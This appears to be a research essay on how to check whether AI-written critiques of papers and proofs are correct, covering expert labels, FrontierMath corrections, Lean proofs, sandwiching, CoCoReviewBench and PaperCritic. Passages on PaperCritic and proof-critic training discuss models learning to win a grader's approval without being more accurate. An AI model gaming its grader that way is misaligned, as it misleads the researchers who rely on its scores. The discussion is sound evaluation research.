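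This is good evidence for human labels. If scientists could recognise only the flaws that people in their field already look for, they would probably have rejected many more of the AI-only criticisms.

Some of their rejections are also easy to verify. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air quality for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution. The expert replied that lines 489 to 496 of the paper describe such a correction. Anyone can look up those lines, so this verdict doesn't depend on the expert's authority. In 37 comments, the scientists said that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it.

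Experts have a different advantage when they judge significance. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep this information internally and nobody expects authors to publish it. An outsider wouldn't know that, but the expert's verdict only shows what the field expects. Someone who thinks particle physicists should publish these details could accept all the expert's facts and still consider the criticism significant.

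A fourth human reviewer might have raised many of the AI-only criticisms, because human reviewers also rarely repeat each other. Only 26% of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper.

The matching is also imperfect. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare the criticisms because there were 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it wrongly matched 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs and missed 12.9% of the similar ones. It compared each AI criticism with about 24 human ones, so if it wrongly matched 3.2% of those independently, more than half of the criticisms that no human had made would still get a match. The real share may be lower, especially if the 164 pairs were harder than average, and Kim and colleagues corrected their percentages for these errors. But the correction can't show which criticisms were wrongly counted as matched or unmatched,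 and these mistakes tend to make the two groups' correctness rates look more alike.

### Errors that experts missed and then confirmed

A recent correction to FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, gives more direct evidence that experts can confirm flaws they had missed. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath test, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

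AI appears to have pointed out errors here that experts had missed and that people then confirmed, probably on a large scale. But Epoch AI doesn't say how many flags its reviewers rejected, so nobody can calculate how often the AI was right. It also doesn't separate the errors that AI found from those that people found. The rise from a third to 42% could mean that the later review found more errors, or that the 42% includes errors that weren't fatal.

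The confirmations are easier to trust than most verdicts on peer reviews, because every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer. A mathematician who doubts a flag can redo the disputed step. If an answer key was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly would have been marked wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a significant increase in AI mathematics capabilities on the new version. Better answer keys may explain some of that increase, but newer models could too.

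The corrected problems may still contain errors, since the mathematicians who first vetted FrontierMath also thought they had finished checking it.

Kim and colleagues describe a smaller case involving a paper that used a neural network to calculate the behaviour of electrons. The main text gave one formula, the algorithm seemed to use another, and the paper didn't make clear which was right. GPT-5.2 used the paper's code to find this apparent mismatch, which no other reviewer on the panel, human or AI, had checked. The expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had looked at the code, and admitted that they don't regularly do so themselves because it takes too much time.

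### Approvals that nobody can check

The same comment also illustrates a problem with human labels. The expert praised GPT-5.2 for opening the code, but the comment doesn't show that the expert opened it too. If GPT-5.2 had misread the code, an expert who doesn't usually check code might have approved the criticism anyway.

For most AI-only criticisms, no test or later calculation confirmed the scientists' verdicts. Their 81.8% approval rate includes both the real flaws and the invented ones that they accepted. If they accepted 95% of real flaws and 20% of invented ones, then 82% of the AI-only criticisms described real flaws. If they instead accepted 60% of invented ones, only 62% of the criticisms did. Both cases produce the same approval rate, so we can't tell from the verdicts which is closer to the truth.

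Scientists approved AI-only criticisms about as often as criticisms that humans had also made, but this doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. A human reviewer who independently raises the same issue provides another reason to believe it, while an AI-only criticism is supported only by the AI's argument and the scientist's verdict. If invented flaws are more convincing when they concern things that scientists rarely check, such as code, AI-only criticisms could be less accurate and still be approved at a similar rate.

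More experts can help. First Proof is a project that tests AI models on hard mathematics problems. According to Harvard FAS, two or three referees reviewed each problem in First Proof's second batch and gave the AI's proofs one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected. If a proof needed revision, the referees also noted whether it had mathematical mistakes or only inadequate citations, which separates correctness from a less important kind of flaw.

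Even so, the grades were partly a matter of judgment. Scientific American reports that the organisers called a proof basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, and that some answers were borderline. The graders finished in two days, while reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. They may have needed less time because each proof answered one set question, but they still had little time to reconsider their grades.

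After First Proof's first batch, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of its model's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, mathematicians then found potential holes in at least one of the six. Experts labeling the proofs in the first week could therefore have marked a faulty one as correct, and a critique that found the hole would have counted as wrong.

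### What the substitutes leave out

Planted flaws avoid this uncertainty, but they can be unlike natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs were. People can also plant only the kinds of flaw they know about. Planted flaws can therefore test whether critics find errors that a particular rater would overlook, but not errors that nobody understands yet, such as a common type of security hole that nobody has discovered.

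Running a program can reveal a kind of flaw nobody knew about, because the program's output doesn't depend on anyone's theory of why it fails. But tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. If a program passes every test but fails on an input that a critique describes, a researcher who relies on the tests will count a real flaw as invented. Tests also don't check whether a program is hard to maintain or does something its users don't need.

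A formal proof covers every input, and the programming language Lean rejects any proof with a false step. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all for manuscripts without Lean proofs. Three is a small number, but the pattern is consistent with Lean catching errors that other checks miss.

However, Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 problems stated in Lean. Epoch AI took 50 of these from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. It warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that there may be errors. If a statement leaves out a condition, a model can prove something easier than the real problem and still pass.

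A Lean proof may also differ from the argument that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

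Raters who use Lean to label critiques may reject correct ones. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true even if a step in the written paper is false, so a critique of that step can be right even though the theorem passed Lean's checks.

Engineers' acceptance of review comments shows which comments they find useful in real work, but it is a weak test of correctness. An invented bug counts as a success for the critic if an engineer responds with a harmless but unnecessary change. A real bug counts as a failure if the engineer agrees it exists but leaves it alone because the program will soon be retired. Acceptance also doesn't measure how many bugs the critic never mentioned.

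Another approach is to have less expert raters judge critiques, perhaps with help from an AI model, and score their verdicts against those of experts. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability is supposed to fall between the two groups'. For example, contractors and biologists could judge the same critiques of biology papers. If help from a model brings the contractors' verdicts closer to the biologists', that suggests the help works.

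Sandwiching tests whether raters can judge flaws they couldn't have found, which is what developers need to know. But it works only if the more expert people who provide the reference verdicts are right. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, all 12 experts accepted a wrong explanation of DNA copying that the AI had caught. If their verdicts had been the reference, a contractor who correctly believed the AI would have been marked wrong.

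Sandwiching also can't test how well people judge flaws that the best experts can't detect. Researchers can only hope that a method that helps contractors match biologists will also help biologists judge claims that no biologist can check. That hope is more reasonable if the method leads people to evidence they can verify. If it mainly makes them trust the model more, they will do better as long as the model is right, but the experiment won't show what happens when it's wrong.

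### Authors, and labels taken from disputes

An author's admission of error is usually convincing because it goes against the author's interest. For example, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes how a human reader noticed that the first public FrontierMath problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that the statement had contained a nonsensical formula, which Epoch AI has since fixed.

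An author's denial of a critique is weaker evidence than agreement, because authors have reason to defend their work. But agreement can also be misleading, since an author whose paper is under review may run an unnecessary experiment rather than argue with the reviewer who asked for it.

Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, tried to get more out of these exchanges by combining them with the views of other reviewers and senior committee members. Their benchmark covers 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences. Language models label the opinions in the human reviews in four steps:

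1. They split each review into single opinions and attach the author's response to each one.
2. They group opinions on the same topic. If two opinions in a group conflict, a model reads the meta-review, in which a senior committee member sums up the discussion, and decides which opinion it supports.
3. If the author explicitly disputes an opinion, a model uses the meta-review in the same way to choose between the author and the reviewer.
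4. They discard the opinions that lose and keep the longest remaining one in each group.

An opinion therefore counts as correct if nobody openly disputed it, or if a language model classified it as supported by the meta-review. Of about 115,900 groups of opinions, 108,600 (94%) had one that counted as correct.

Deng and colleagues label an undisputed opinion correct even if no one has checked it. They acknowledge that this misses errors when a paper's authors don't respond or respond too mildly, but argue that it is still better than using raw reviews or asking a language model to judge correctness unaided. The improvement over raw reviews is plausible, since the method removes some errors. The advantage over an unaided language model is less certain, because language models still decide which opinions conflict and how to interpret the meta-review.

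Doctoral students in machine learning checked the labels on 50 papers, and a model's decision counted as accurate if the students agreed with it. The models' decisions were 81% accurate for disputes between reviewers but 67% accurate for disputes between reviewers and authors. The second figure was 80% for accepted papers and only 50% for rejected ones. Deng and colleagues explain that when a meta-review was negative overall, the students tended to side with the reviewer, especially if the meta-review gave no detailed reason. The 50% figure could therefore mean that the models were often wrong or that the rejection influenced the students.

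Meta-reviews often don't discuss the point in dispute. A language model rated how well they covered the main conflicts, and the average rating was below 3 out of 5 even for papers with many disputes. Deng and colleagues conclude that meta-reviews are only a rough guide.

The benchmark is also unreliable for flaws that only an AI finds. It sorts opinions into 23 categories, such as experiments and writing, and scores an AI reviewer only in categories where at least one human commented. This avoids penalising an AI for raising a subject that every human ignored. On average, a paper's reviewers together cover only 9 of the 23 categories. But within a category, the correctness score depends on how well the AI's comments match the human ones, so an AI that finds a fatal error in an experiment can still get a low score if the humans commented only on the experiment's size.

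### Graders checked against the people they replace

Researchers often check an AI grader by comparing its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers, using most of the criticisms to train an AI reviewer and the rest to test it. GPT-5.4 labelled a criticism high-quality if its premises were correct and it raised at least a moderate concern about one of the paper's main claims.

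To check these labels, three doctoral students rated 226 criticisms of seven papers. The average correlation was 0.624 between the model's labels and a student's, and 0.597 between two students' labels. Ryu and colleagues treat this as support for using the model's labels.

The comparison shows that GPT-5.4 fits in about as well as another student would. It doesn't show how accurate any of them are. Suppose two people and a model judge 100 criticisms. Each person is right about 90 of them, and they make their mistakes independently, so they agree with each other on 82. The table compares two models that could be the third judge:

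| | Model A gets right | Model B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| The 81 criticisms that both people get right | 77 | 76 |
| The 18 that only one of them gets right | 18 | 0 |
| The 1 that neither gets right | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 76% |
| Agreement with each person | 86% | 86% |

Both models agree with each person more often than the two people agree with each other. But Model A is right in every case that either person gets wrong, while Model B is wrong in all of those cases and a few others. The models can't be told apart from the agreement figures alone.

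The PaperCritic figures are correlations instead of percentages, but they have the same problem. If everyone's errors were independent, the correlation between two raters would be the product of their correlations with the truth. Each student's correlation with the truth would then be √0.597, or 0.77, and the model's would be 0.624 / 0.77, or 0.81, making the model slightly more accurate than the students. But if the model learned some of the students' misconceptions from the papers and reviews it was trained on, their errors aren't independent, and the model could be less accurate than they are.

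The difference between the correlations of 0.624 and 0.597 is also too small to mean much, because a correlation of this size from 226 criticisms is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The criticisms also come from only seven papers.

The correlations also wouldn't reveal whether the model was much too strict, because a model that scores every criticism lower than the students do can still rank the criticisms in the same order. GPT-5.4 labelled 45% of the 23,215 criticisms as not sound, while Kim and colleagues' scientists rejected only 10% to 14%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the papers and definitions differ and GPT-5.4 counted uncertain cases as unsound.

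Errors in GPT-5.4's labels can affect both PaperCritic's training and its test score. Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic to repeat criticisms that GPT-5.4 had approved, and rewarded it using a smaller model trained on GPT-5.4's judgments of soundness. GPT-5.4 then graded the results. PaperCritic scored 45.1, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 39.3 and Claude Opus 5 at 39.1. The score combines the share of a model's criticisms that were high-quality with the share of known high-quality criticisms that the model found. If GPT-5.4 wrongly approves a certain kind of criticism, PaperCritic can learn to write more of that kind and get credit for it on the test.

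Ryu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, and PaperCritic's lead grew to about 11 points. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of GPT-5.4. However, different AI models can share errors, and the list of known high-quality criticisms still came from GPT-5.4's labels.

Seven experts also each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the two systems were equally good, at least five would prefer PaperCritic's about 23% of the time. Ryu and colleagues reasonably call this evidence preliminary.

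Kim and colleagues' automatic benchmark shows how much can change when a grader with good agreement replaces people. On the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with each other. Kim and colleagues then used an AI grader to score reviews on 78 papers. The following table gives the average share of criticisms per paper that were correct, highly significant and well supported, according to the scientists and to the AI grader:

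| AI reviewer | Scientists | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the scientists rated reviews of 82 papers and the reviews may differ. But four missing papers are unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. The grader ranked the reviewers in the same order as the scientists did, while widening GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini from 10 points to 36. Perhaps it credits good criticisms that scientists undervalue, or perhaps it overrates GPT-5.2's style. Near-human agreement on individual criticisms did not prevent this difference, and it can't show whose verdicts are better.

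### From expert scores to automatic labels

Human labels can still be useful if researchers check the results in other ways. Shao and colleagues trained a model on experts' scores of critiques, then began rewarding their proof critic for high marks from that model. The average quality of the critic's critiques then rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

However, the same second model also measured the improvement. Some of the gain may come from critiques with fewer invented defects, and some from critiques that this model scores higher without their being more accurate. To separate the two, experts would have to score critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which. The critic's accuracy at grading proofs stayed the same, so the new reward did no harm there, but that doesn't show that the critiques became more accurate.

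Shao and colleagues later replaced human labels for new proofs with an automatic process. The critic writes several independent critiques of each proof. Whenever a critique claims a defect, the model checks it several times and accepts it if most of the checks confirm the defect. The proof's label is the lowest grade that any critique gave it, provided enough accepted critiques gave that grade. If no critique contains a confirmed defect, the proof gets full marks. The process discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

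In the last two rounds of training, this process did all the labelling. Shao and colleagues report that its labels aligned well with expert judgments but give no figures.

The label for full marks is more doubtful because it depends on finding no flaws. As with human raters, repeating the search won't reveal a flaw that the critic lacks the knowledge to recognise. Repeated checks may not catch an invented defect either, because one model can accept the same false argument every time.

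Shao and colleagues did have experts grade the final proofs for several contests. Their system fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. All the proofs that experts considered complete had also passed 64 checks by the model. The experts' grades are better evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 because they came from outside the training process.

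But these are contest problems, and experts can check such proofs in a reasonable time. Some newer AI proofs are much harder to check. OpenAI has a 1,147-page AI-written proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.
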